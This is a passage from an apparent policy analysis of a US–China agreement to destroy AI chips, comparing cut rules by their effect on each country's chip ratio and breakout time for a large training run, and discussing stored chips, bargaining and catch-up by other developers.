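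### Unequal starting stocks

80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 imply a smaller ratio, at least seven to one. The next table uses round numbers of 16 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 1 million for China, and gives the time each country would need for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Larger country keeps | Smaller country keeps | Ratio | Time for the run |
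|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 16 | 1 day and 14.5 days |
| Each destroys 90% | 1,600,000 | 100,000 | 16 | 9 days and 145 days |
| Each destroys 900,000 | 15,100,000 | 100,000 | 151 | 1 day and 145 days |
| Same ceiling for both | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 145 days each |

China would have little reason to accept equal percentage cuts. They look fair and keep the ratio between the two countries' chip stocks, but they leave the United States, which has more chips, able to break out in nine days. A common ceiling gives both countries the same breakout time, but the United States would have little reason to accept it because it would have to destroy more than 99% of its chips while China destroyed 90%.

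A compromise in which a country destroys most of its chips and stores some could let it quickly regain its lead. Suppose that the larger country destroys 90% of its chips, keeps 100,000 running, and stores the other 1.5 million. It would have the same number of running chips as its rival, but only while the rest stayed in storage. If the stored chips came back into use in ten days, the larger country could finish the run in about 18 days, while a rival that had destroyed the rest of its chips would need 145.

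The United States might be able to accept a larger cut than these numbers suggest. ChinaTalk argues that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so losing a large share of compute sets a country back fewer steps than people expect. Gan reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In his model, a follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. Taken literally, a ratio of 16 would let the United States destroy 90% of its chips while China destroyed none and still have 1.6 times as many as China, but with a ratio of seven it would have only 0.7 times as many. A president is unlikely to destroy any chips before intelligence agencies have settled which ratio is closer.

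China's smaller stock also gives it less to bargain with. Its negotiators might ask for something other than chips in return for an equal percentage cut, such as access to foreign chip-making equipment for civilian production. That access would make the destroyed chips easier to replace.

An agreement between the two countries alone wouldn't last indefinitely, however they divided the cuts. Scher and colleagues expect that, without global enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. Each chip the two governments destroyed would also give countries outside the agreement a larger share of the remaining chips.
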